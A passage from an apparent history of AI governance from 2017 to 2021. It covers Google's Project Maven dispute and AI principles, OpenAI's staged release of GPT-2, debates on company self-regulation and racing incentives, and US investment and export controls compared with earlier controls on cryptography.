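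### Project Maven

Google wrote its principles after a dispute with its staff. The Pentagon had far more drone footage than its analysts could watch, and in 2017 it started Project Maven to have software pick out objects in the footage. That September Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools for the project. The contract became public in March 2018.

Google described the work as "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, and executives argued that it would help save lives. This did not reassure the protesters, because the same software could improve the targeting of drone strikes, as Castelino (2018) explained in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. They wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking the company to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against ever building technology for war.

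More than 3,000 employees had signed by mid-April. Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, then told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and that she was sorry it had signed the contract without them. Outside academics backed the protest in ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. The number of employee signatures passed 4,000, and Firstpost later put it above 4,600. At least a dozen people resigned.

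On 1 June Greene told her staff that the contract would run out in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but it chose to finish the agreed work. According to The Star (2018), one protester wrote to the others that Greene had also ruled out similar Pentagon contracts. The policy Google published on 7 June was narrower than the restriction the protester described.

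Maven was a small contract, reportedly worth between $9 million and $15 million. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that the work might conflict with its new principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles were at most part of the reason. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir.

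### Google's principles and the bodies that applied them

In the AI Principles of 7 June 2018, Google set seven objectives. Its AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards, and Google would try to limit harmful uses. It also named four kinds of AI that it would not build:

- Technology likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it.
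- Weapons, and other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so.
- Surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms.
- Technology whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

A guided missile would clearly fall under the second item, but Maven probably would not. A program that labels vehicles in video has many uses, and its maker could argue that its principal purpose is to save analysts time. Google also planned to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how the company would be accountable for keeping to the principles.

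Google's own staff carried out its reviews, completing more than 100 by December 2018. By then the company had also decided not to offer a general face recognition service for the time being. Microsoft had an internal committee, Aether, to advise executives on sensitive uses of AI. Eric Horvitz, who helped lead it, said in April 2018 that the company had turned down significant sales as a result. DeepMind made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google in 2014, but Google never published the names of the board's members.

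Companies' internal committees knew the products well and could stop a sale before anyone got hurt. But outsiders had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what the committees did, and could not tell how often executives overruled their advice.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year and advise Google on subjects such as face recognition, but it had no power over the company's products.

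More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James's appointment, citing her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined his seat. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

The council collapsed in a dispute over its membership before it was clear whether Google would take its advice. Google had picked the eight members without a public process, so it had no good answer when people asked why they should represent everyone else. Companies have no equivalent of the elections and confirmation hearings that governments use to handle such disputes.

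### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI that it would not build and promised instead to use "appropriate human oversight" and to align its work with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to Jersey Evening Post (2025). Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead, as quoted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The privacy group EPIC correctly objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had broken its promise, though Google had not needed anyone's permission to do so.

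In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, while its researchers protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract includes a statement that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reported that Google accepted it had no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions. Legal experts doubted that the limits were enforceable.

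About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, later rising to about 1,000. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why they had less influence than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, so Google no longer stood out. Layoffs had weakened employees' position. Google had also shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organise, a change it made after Maven. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned that October over the company's military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). This fits Leung's forecast that researchers' influence would fade.

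### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had learned from 8 million web pages. Given a short opening, it could write a page or more of coherent prose, although it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. AI researchers usually published their models, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version of GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk.

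Researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI was right to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejected comparisons with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release, though its author was unsure of the right answer. Other critics pointed out that secrecy kept the model from academics who could study its flaws, while a well-funded propagandist could train another. OpenAI agreed that some groups could copy its work and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

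OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters in May 2019, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November, and meanwhile gave the larger versions to outside partners for testing. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free computing.

OpenAI cited its partners' research when it released the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average score rose from 6.07 for the May model to 6.72 for the August model, but only to 6.91 for the full model, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. A team at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company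 considered too unreliable to use alone. After nine months, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

That doesn't settle who was right, because the delay may have prevented some misuse, OpenAI may have failed to detect it, or the risk may have been small all along. Still, OpenAI had asked outsiders to look for dangers in the model and used their findings to decide on its release. But by November others had released larger models, and OpenAI could not have stopped them. It asked governments to measure AI's progress and effects more systematically, which would have given developers better evidence for release decisions.

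### Leung's argument that companies should lead

In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, the text of a 2018 talk, Leung (2019) argued that companies should lead in governing AI, at least at first. She accepted the usual reasons for looking to states: they have political authority, only they can pass laws, and their job is to provide public goods that nobody else will pay for. But she thought states were losing the ability to use these advantages.

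Her first premise was that states are poorly equipped to lead when a technology is new. Like other scholars, she thought that laws lag behind technology and that officials lack expertise, so they either restrict it out of fear or do too little too late. She added that AI's problems cross borders, and that a state has little authority outside its own territory.

The second premise was that the leading AI laboratories do not have these handicaps. They see new results first, employ the people who understand them, and often belong to companies that already operate around the world.

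The third was that companies can have selfish reasons to govern AI well. Clumsy regulation is expensive, so a company may prefer to adopt sensible practices before a government imposes worse ones. Public anger drives away customers and staff, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently found. A company planning for the long term also needs stable markets and societies. Companies already did some of this work. IBM and the security company RSA, for example, developed strong encryption products that largely became American standards and then spread abroad.

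The argument depends most on the third premise. A company that fears an expensive law can behave better, but it can also lobby against the law or advertise its good intentions, and both may cost less. Public pressure works only on conduct that the public can see. Leung conceded that pressure sometimes fails and that some companies care little about ethics and get away with it. She also agreed that companies cannot pass laws and that outside groups often need to check whether companies keep their promises. When asked whether the unelected laboratories would share the public's sense of right and wrong, she replied that the public might reasonably trade some democratic control for speed and better design. But she had no remedy for the public if the companies chose badly.

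Readers later objected that Leung had compared the best company conduct with the worst regulation. The laws she had in mind go out of date faster than rules that set goals and leave companies to show how they will meet them, like those of Britain's nuclear regulator.

About three years after the talk, a researcher from her old group at Oxford thought the situation had changed. The European Commission had proposed a broad AI law, and people had a better idea of what sensible policy would look like. The researcher expected companies to be good at developing technical standards but saw no reason to let them redesign competition law. Companies had incentives to act well, but it was unclear whether these outweighed their other incentives.

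### Why companies may cut corners together

Askell and colleagues examined companies' incentives to make AI safe. Companies that make ordinary products have three commercial reasons to make them safe: customers pay more for safe products, victims can sue, and regulators can punish. All three are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network, many of the people it harms never bought it, and no company could pay for the worst disasters. In 2019 there was also little regulation aimed at AI.

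Competition can weaken the incentives further. Suppose companies A and B are building similar systems, and each can either test carefully or rush. These invented figures give their expected profits in millions of dollars:

| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests carefully | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 10, B earns 80 |
| A rushes | A earns 80, B earns 10 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

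If B is careful, A earns 80 by rushing and 60 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 30 by rushing and 10 by being careful. Rushing therefore pays better for A whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both rush and earn 30, although they could have earned 60 each by being careful. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by not cooperating. The public also loses because it has to live with less tested systems.

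Trusting B doesn't by itself give A a reason to be careful. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will be careful, then, in millions of dollars, being careful is worth 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 50*p*, to A, and rushing is worth 80*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 + 50*p*. Rushing is worth $20 million more even if A is certain that B will be careful.

Askell and colleagues identified five changes that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other more, gain more when all of them are careful, lose less when they are careful alone, gain less when they rush alone, or lose more when all of them rush. For example, suppose customers learn to recognise a badly tested system, so a company that rushes alone earns 55 instead of 80. Rushing is then worth 30 + 25*p*, and A should be careful if it is more than 80% confident that B will be careful. If the companies also share safety research,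 a company that is careful alone might earn 20 instead of 10, and A would need to be only about 67% confident.

A government can change the result even if the companies don't trust each other. With the original figures, a company does better to test carefully in every case if the expected fine for rushing is more than $20 million. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that rush, the fine itself has to exceed $40 million.

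In these terms, signing the Asilomar principles could make developers trust each other a little more, but it did not change what they gained by rushing. Askell and colleagues wanted companies to go further, for example by doing safety research together and letting outsiders examine their work. They also noted that industries regulate themselves with mixed success. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real sanctions.

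All three worked for or advised OpenAI, and they acknowledged the limits of their model. It assumes that being first is valuable, but a later company can sometimes learn from the leader's mistakes and do better. Real companies also choose how careful to be and may not know whether a rival has kept its word. They deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that cheats may lose the others' cooperation next time. That threat would disappear if a single breakthrough put one company far ahead.

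### Ethics washing and the limits of principles

Some critics suspected that companies were publishing ethical principles mainly to avoid binding law. They called this ethics washing, after greenwashing, in which polluters advertise their concern for the environment. In 2018 Ben Wagner, an academic in Vienna, argued that ethics was becoming a way to escape regulation. He proposed criteria for recognising a serious effort, such as independent oversight and transparent decision-making.

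The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on an expert group that wrote AI guidelines for the European Commission. In April 2019, he complained that industry had far more seats than ethicists and that the group had softened its "red lines" against uses such as autonomous weapons.

Companies' motives for publishing principles are hard to prove, and some companies also asked for laws, as Microsoft did with face recognition. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that AI lacked the things that make those principles work in medicine, a criticism that applies even to sincere companies.

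Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas developers answer to employers and shareholders. Medicine has a long tradition of professional standards, while people come to AI from many fields with different customs. Hospitals have ethics committees and established procedures for hard cases, but developers had few proven methods for turning a word such as "fairness" into software. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, but a developer who ignores a company's principles usually risks nothing comparable.

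In a 2018 experiment, researchers at North Carolina State University asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers how they would handle 11 ethical problems at work. Some first read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. Reading it made no significant difference to their answers. However, the study only tested the effect of reading a code once, and a code backed by training and penalties might do better.

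In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich analysed 84 sets of principles or guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Guidelines that included the same principle often differed on what it meant, why it mattered and how to achieve it.

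Those disagreements matter as soon as somebody has to build something. A bank that wants a fair loan program, for instance, might try to approve the same share of applicants from two groups or to make mistakes equally often about both. In many cases it cannot do both, and a principle in favour of fairness won't help it choose.

### What voluntary practice can give to lawmakers

One reply to the critics is that companies' voluntary practices can give legislators content for later laws. If companies have already tried a practice, officials can see what it costs and whether it works before making it compulsory, which eases the timing problem. With GPT-2, for example, OpenAI published a model card, a short document describing the model's uses and known weaknesses. It gave officials an example of what a disclosure rule might require. The safety policies that AI companies published from 2023 gave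 officials far more detailed material.

Leung's best example came from biotechnology. Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening customers, in case someone wanted to build a dangerous virus. A few years later, the American government adopted screening as official policy.

But the government's 2010 guidance was also voluntary. The White House did not announce until 2024 that scientists with federal research money would have to buy DNA from companies that screen. Before then, a DNA company could save money by not screening, while its more careful competitors paid to do it.

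## National security tools and forecasts of state control, 2017 to 2021

While companies were writing principles, the American government began to restrict who could invest in the AI industry and who could buy from it, mainly because of rivalry with China. It used laws on foreign investment and exports, which do not deal with how companies test their systems. Scholars at Oxford tried to predict how far these restrictions would go. Leung looked for a pattern in earlier technologies, and she and seven colleagues later ranked ten legal powers by how likely the government was to use them on AI.

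### Chinese investment and the law of 2018

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese military was already using AI in uncrewed aircraft and submarines. American defence officials had been planning since 2014 to use new technology, including AI, to keep the US military lead.

Chinese investors could acquire some American technology by investing in the companies that made it. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) described how the US government tried to stop this. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases that might threaten national security. President Gerald Ford created it in 1975, when oil-producing countries were investing heavily in America, and since 1988 presidents have had the power to block a purchase. In December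 2016 Barack Obama blocked a Chinese buyer from acquiring the American part of Aixtron, a German maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. In September 2017 Donald Trump blocked a Chinese-backed purchase of the American chip maker Lattice.

But the committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of a company. Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, warned that Chinese investors were avoiding review through joint ventures, minority stakes and early investments in start-ups. Senator John Cornyn cited their report in June 2017 when he announced a bill to close the gap. It became law in August 2018 as the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA).

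FIRRMA lets the committee review smaller stakes if the American company works with critical technology, runs critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data about Americans. The stake must also give the investor a member or observer on the board, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in important decisions. Suppose a Chinese fund buys 5% of a start-up that makes image-recognition software, and one of its partners sits in on board meetings. Before FIRRMA, the committee could not have reviewed the deal, because a 5% stake does not give control. Under the final rules, which took effect in February 2020, it can if the software counts as critical technology.

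FIRRMA defines critical technology by referring to the government's export control lists, so whether AI counts depends on export law. Another 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act, added a category for "emerging and foundational" technologies. The Commerce Department had to decide what belonged in it, and its decision on AI would therefore affect both what American companies could sell abroad and whose investment they could accept.

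### A long list and a narrow rule

On 19 November 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public how it should identify emerging technologies critical to national security. It suggested 14 categories. The entry for AI was the longest, with eleven parts, including neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, language processing, planning, faked audio and video, AI cloud services and AI chips. The examples included machine translation, game playing and teaching software. Controls on everything in the list would have covered software that millions of people already used for free.

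Export controls can affect a company's staff as well as its sales. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technical data to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If the department had put deep learning on the list, a laboratory in California might have needed a licence before an Indian engineer on a work visa could read its code.

The department received 245 comments by 10 January 2019, including some from Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Many companies and researchers objected that controls would obstruct the exchange of ideas, make recruitment harder and put American companies at a disadvantage. In February Lynne Parker, a White House technology official, said the final list would be much shorter.

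In early 2020 the department announced a control on AI software, but it covered only programs for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. The department issued this rule through a procedure separate from the review it had begun in 2018. Later in 2020 it added its first emerging technologies to the control list. These were certain ingredients for chemical weapons, some biological equipment and six other technologies, two of them for making advanced chips. None was a general AI method such as deep learning. The department had coordinated these later controls with other countries, but it imposed the imagery software rule unilaterally, so a foreign customer could still look for a similar program elsewhere.

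The department placed stricter controls on particular buyers. By 2020 its blacklist, the Entity List, included Huawei, China's national supercomputing centres, and Chinese AI companies that helped the government monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In September 2020 the department also restricted exports to SMIC, China's leading chip maker. Restricting a buyer avoids the problem of defining AI, because officials need evidence about only one customer. But the general rules on graphics processors, the chips most developers used to train neural networks, remained light.

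### The Pentagon's AI centre and the national commission

The Pentagon wanted to use AI as well as keep it from China. In June 2018, the month Google said it would leave Project Maven, the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate about 600 military AI projects. In August a defence act raised funding for AI defence technologies from $16 million to about $93 million, according to Leung. That can only be part of the Pentagon's AI spending, since the unclassified portion had already passed $600 million in 2016. For the 2020 fiscal year, the Pentagon planned to spend about $900 million on AI and machine learning, and another $3.7 billion on uncrewed and autonomous systems.

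The centre oversaw military projects and had no authority over what companies sold to civilians. At a White House meeting with AI companies in May 2018, the Trump administration had promised them a "free market approach". The government was restricting the industry's dealings with foreigners but largely left its domestic business alone.

The August act also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study how the United States could use AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In March 2021 the commission recommended raising federal funding for non-defence AI research to $32 billion by the 2026 fiscal year. That was nearly 28 times the roughly $1.15 billion Congress had provided for 2020, part of which was for related fields such as robotics. The commission wanted another $12 billion for chip research.

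The commission wanted more export controls but acknowledged a difficult choice. Controls that were too weak would let competitors get sensitive technology, while overly strong ones could stifle innovation and make American companies less competitive. Officials had faced the same choice with their list in 2018, and had so far leaned towards weaker controls on software.

### Ten powers the government already had

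Fischer and colleagues asked how else the government might influence AI. They considered only national security motives and existing law, and left out emergency powers. They ranked ten policy levers by their own judgement of how likely the government was to use each one, but gave no numerical probabilities.

| Lever | Legal basis | Possible effect on an AI company | Likelihood in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
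| Research funding | Annual budgets and the laws behind agencies such as the NSF | Brings in money, with light or close supervision | In use; further use likely |
| Foreign investment restrictions | Defense Production Act, section 721, and FIRRMA | Costs it an investor or a buyer | In use; further use likely |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act and related regulations | Closes some foreign markets and limits the work of foreign staff | In use; further use likely |
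| Visa vetting | Immigration and Nationality Act, and a 2020 presidential proclamation | Delays or prevents hiring from abroad | In limited use; further use plausible |
| Expanded visas | Immigration and Nationality Act | Makes hiring from abroad easier | Major reform unlikely; smaller changes depend on the administration |
| Secrecy orders | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Blocks a patent and forbids disclosure | Some chance of isolated use already; extensive use highly unlikely outside a crisis |
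| Prepublication screening | A Reagan-era directive for federally funded research; otherwise voluntary | Asks it to edit or withhold a paper | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |
| Priority orders and other industrial powers | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Makes it serve government orders first | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |
| Antitrust enforcement | Sherman, Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Acts | Fines it, restricts it or breaks it up | Unlikely for security reasons |
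| "Born secret" classification | Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, as a model | Makes its research secret from the start | Very unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |

The government's influence through **research funding** depends on the agency. At the NSF, outside experts assess applications and researchers run their own projects. Programme managers at DARPA influence the technical direction, check progress against milestones and often classify the work. The government usually keeps a right to use the results for its own purposes. But the influence that came with funding had weakened since the Cold War. The federal share of American research spending fell from 65% in 1960 to 24% in 2016, and a company with billions of its own can refuse a grant.

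**Foreign investment restrictions** already seemed to have reduced foreign purchases of American AI companies by 2021. But they affect only one way of acquiring technology, and they deprive start-ups of capital. Fischer and colleagues saw no organised government effort to replace the lost investment. **Export controls** have a similar drawback, because companies that lose foreign sales have less money for research.

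Consular officers vet visa applicants against a secret list of sensitive fields. A leaked version from 2002 already included AI and neural networks. An officer can refuse a visa if there are reasonable grounds to believe the applicant intends to take controlled technology or information out of the country illegally. In May 2020, Trump also restricted visas for Chinese researchers and graduate students with ties to organisations that supported China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. Visa controls may stop some people from taking practical know-how abroad, but large data thefts mostly happen through hacking, and companies also lose technology through investments and takeovers.

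Expanding visas for researchers could strengthen the United States and leave rivals with fewer experts. After the Second World War, the US government brought in about 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians, partly to keep them from other countries. In a 2019 survey of leading AI researchers, nearly 70% of those working in the United States called visa and immigration problems serious for the field. Stricter vetting worsens these problems by making the process slower and less predictable.

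**Secrecy orders** apply only to patent applications. An order can forbid an inventor to sell or license an invention to anyone except the government, and violations carry up to two years in prison. In 2020, 5,915 orders were in force, only 21 of them on private inventors. Inventors can ask for compensation but must prove how much money they lost, which is difficult because they were never allowed to sell the invention. The orders are poorly suited to AI because researchers usually put their work online long before the government could block a patent.

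**Prepublication screening** has a precedent in biology. In 2011 a federal advisory board recommended removing details from two papers on how a bird flu virus could spread between mammals. For AI, researchers disagreed about whether any publication was dangerous enough to justify screening, and there were far too many papers for a small office to read. No government board was involved in OpenAI's decision to delay the release of GPT-2.

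Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers. This makes sense for chips or data-centre time, which are in limited supply. Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine how the power would be used for software, though in October 2023 President Joe Biden invoked the Act to make companies report on their most powerful models. The Act also provides for a reserve of executives who can join the government in an emergency, but AI researchers would have to volunteer.

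Through **antitrust enforcement**, the government could threaten to sue a company to get its cooperation, or drop a case to reward it. But judges must approve settlements in government antitrust cases, and it is unclear whether they may consider national security. The low ranking applies only to these security uses, not to ordinary competition cases such as the Justice Department's October 2020 suit against Google.

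**"Born secret" classification** under the Atomic Energy Act makes research relevant to building nuclear weapons secret as soon as it exists, even if a private person did it without government money. The government would need a new law to do the same to AI, so this classification fits awkwardly in a review of existing powers. Fischer and colleagues included it to show how far American controls had gone in the past.

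Many of these powers date from the Cold War, when government programmes dominated nuclear physics and cryptography. In 2021, companies led AI research, shared much of it openly, and could sue the government or threaten to move abroad. The highest-ranked powers work through money and trade, and the government already had agencies to use them. The lower-ranked secrecy measures would have needed either the cooperation of researchers who were used to publishing or a much stronger fear of foreign enemies.

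### Leung's model of state, companies and researchers

Leung's 2019 thesis examines the broader question of how relations between the state and an industry change as a technology matures. She called AI a strategic general purpose technology, meaning one that can make its developers rich, has a large effect on national security, and is useful in many parts of the economy. She chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography from seven earlier candidates. She left out nuclear technology, for instance, because she thought its uses were too limited.

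Her model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from harm. Companies want profit, and researchers want to pursue their work freely. These goals stay the same as the technology matures, but the balance of power changes with who pays for research, who can invent, who makes the law and how worried the public is.

In the phase of emergence and promise, the state pays for research that is too uncertain for investors. During commercialisation and proliferation, companies take over most of the funding, and the technology spreads abroad. The state then begins to worry about what other countries could do with it. In consolidation and contestation, a few companies dominate the market and their conflicts with the state become sharper. A well-publicised accident or misuse typically starts this last phase. Leung dated the phases as follows:

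| | Emergence and promise | Commercialisation and proliferation | Consolidation and contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | From 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | From 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | From 1991 |
| AI | 1956–2012 | From 2013 | Not yet reached in 2019 |

These dates are little help in predicting when the state will act. The opening phase took ten years in cryptography, 34 in aerospace and 56 in AI. Commercialisation took between eight and 20 years in the older technologies. If it takes as long in AI, the last phase will start between 2021 and 2033.

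Aerospace companies and the American state mostly cooperated. Parts of the industry could not have survived without the government as a customer. The two sides clashed in the 1990s because companies wanted to export satellites that officials wanted to keep from rivals. Two of the companies, Loral and Hughes, gave in to the government. Researchers had little independent influence because the state or the companies funded them.

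The state's role in biotechnology was more scattered. Three agencies regulated the products, and more than two dozen committees shared responsibility for protecting the country from biological attack but had no common plan.

### Three forecasts from the thesis

Leung expected the state to increasingly restrict AI companies, mostly for national security and with tools such as export controls. In her model, the state gains power as an industry matures, because lawmakers can then target particular products and companies. This contradicted a common view at the time that the companies were too powerful to regulate. Her forecast of growing restrictions needed the least foresight, since FIRRMA was already law and the Commerce Department had published its long list by the time she submitted the thesis in July 2019.

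Leung also expected companies to split over working with the state. Some would refuse on ethical grounds, while others would sell to it with little resistance from staff or the public. Military work is a commercial risk only if customers or employees are likely to punish a company for it, and she found no such backlash in aerospace. This split, too, was already visible in the different choices Google and Palantir had made about Maven.

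Leung's expectation that researchers would lose influence was bolder, since Google's employees had won their dispute only a year before. She thought this might happen as more researchers entered the field, as company laboratories became more commercial, or as the state restricted their work. Researchers had bargaining power because they were scarce, but between 2012 and 2017 enrolment in introductory AI courses had tripled at several leading American universities, and enrolment in machine learning courses had grown fivefold.

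### How cryptography escaped its controls

Cryptography, the science of secret codes, shows what can happen when a government tries to contain software. Until the 1970s the American government did nearly all the country's research on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Each person publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. Researchers at MIT soon worked out a practical version, which companies could build into ordinary products.

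This threatened the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 1977 its officials told Fred Weingarten of the NSF that the law gave the NSA sole control of cryptography research, but they backed down when he challenged the claim. That July an NSA employee warned the organisers of an academic conference that papers on encryption could break the law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the NSA tried to block two inventors' patents with secrecy orders, and both orders were lifted after public protests.

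A voluntary screening system did better. From the early 1980s, the NSA invited researchers to submit papers before publication. It asked for few changes and helped some researchers avoid secrecy orders. But the system could not stop anyone who refused to take part. When the NSA asked Xerox to suppress a paper by Ralph Merkle, who worked there, the company agreed, but one of the paper's reviewers put a copy on the internet. The NSA then withdrew its request.

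Export controls lasted longer. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually only a weaker kind abroad. Many did not want to make two products, so they sold the weaker one everywhere, which left Americans less well protected. Foreign competitors could sell strong encryption to the customers American companies had lost. Estimates of those losses ran to hundreds of millions of dollars.

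In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had broken export law and dropped the case in 1996, though even a conviction would not have recovered the copies already distributed. Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish his own encryption program, sued the government in 1995 for restricting his freedom of speech. He won in two federal courts, but the Supreme Court never ruled on the case. The Clinton administration relaxed the export controls on encryption in 1998 and again in 2000.

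Missiles are hard to build and ship, which gives officials many chances to stop them. Software is harder to control because it is easy to copy, and a single copy abroad is enough for it to spread. A foreign programmer can also write a new version from a published paper. If an American court treats code as speech, the government may not even be able to stop its publication in the United States.

Still, for about twenty years the controls kept strong encryption out of many commercial products, which made the NSA's work easier. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the agency also had a secret programme to break widely used encryption and put hidden weaknesses into products.

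As with cryptography, controls on neural networks or reinforcement learning in general would have been nearly impossible to enforce, because researchers publish AI methods online almost immediately. A finished model is easier to protect because its developer can keep the file secret, but a thief who copies the file once has the whole model.

AI chips are physical goods, and few companies make them. In 2021 only Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC ran the most advanced chip factories, and only Nvidia and AMD sold advanced stand-alone graphics processors. Officials can watch a handful of suppliers much more easily than thousands of programmers. The United States would still need help from allies, because only foreign companies made some of the essential chipmaking machines. From October 2022 it focused on controlling advanced chips.

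### How much the forecasts could show

Leung built her model from existing scholarship and intuition, then refined it as she studied the three cases. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but the cases therefore cannot independently test it. AI is a fairer test, though some of her evidence about AI was already in the news when she made her forecasts.

She used only American cases because the United States had led in many important technologies that had existed long enough to study. The thesis is therefore more useful for predicting policy in the United States than elsewhere. A country that imports most of its AI has little to withhold through export controls, and may care more about how foreign products treat its citizens. American law also shaped the cases, since Bernstein could invoke the constitutional protection of speech against the government, which researchers in China could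 hardly do.

The cases also differ in outcome, since the state got what it wanted on satellites but eventually had to loosen its controls on encryption. Together they support the forecast that the American state will use export controls, but not that the controls will work on software. Cryptography also fits the forecast about researchers badly. Zimmermann released PGP and Bernstein sued during what Leung called the last phase, when researchers should be weaker according to the model.

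Leung rated microprocessors as having low security relevance and left them out of her cases. This was an important omission because the government already controlled exports across much of the chip industry, and studying chips might have told her more about which controls could last. The later review of the ten levers discusses chips at length, but Leung co-wrote it, so its agreement with her about export controls is not independent support.

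Leung's summary of her forecasts gives no dates or probabilities. Her forecast that companies could face "increasing" restrictions would fit either one new rule or fifty. Her forecast about researchers is easier to disprove, because a series of successful staff protests would count against it.

Both works are hard to apply to questions about AI safety, mainly because keeping a technology from a rival does little to make it reliable. Suppose a company has built a system that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. An export official may stop the company from selling it to the Chinese military, but the company can still offer it to patients in Ohio without any safety tests. Leung counts protection from accidents among the state's goals, but the export controls she predicted deal mainly with who gets the technology.

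Fischer and colleagues sorted the levers by six goals, all of which concerned strengthening the United States or weakening a rival. One goal, learning more about AI projects, could also help a safety regulator, but they listed only research funding as a way to achieve it. None of the other nine levers would obviously give officials the "insight" into companies' work that Musk had wanted as a first step in 2017.

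Export controls could still help safety by giving the leading companies more time to be careful, as Dafoe thought secrecy might. But the controls do not require those companies to use the time for testing, and American competitors may be only months behind. A military that wants the system quickly may also press the companies to move faster.

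## From national strategies to draft law, 2017 to 2021

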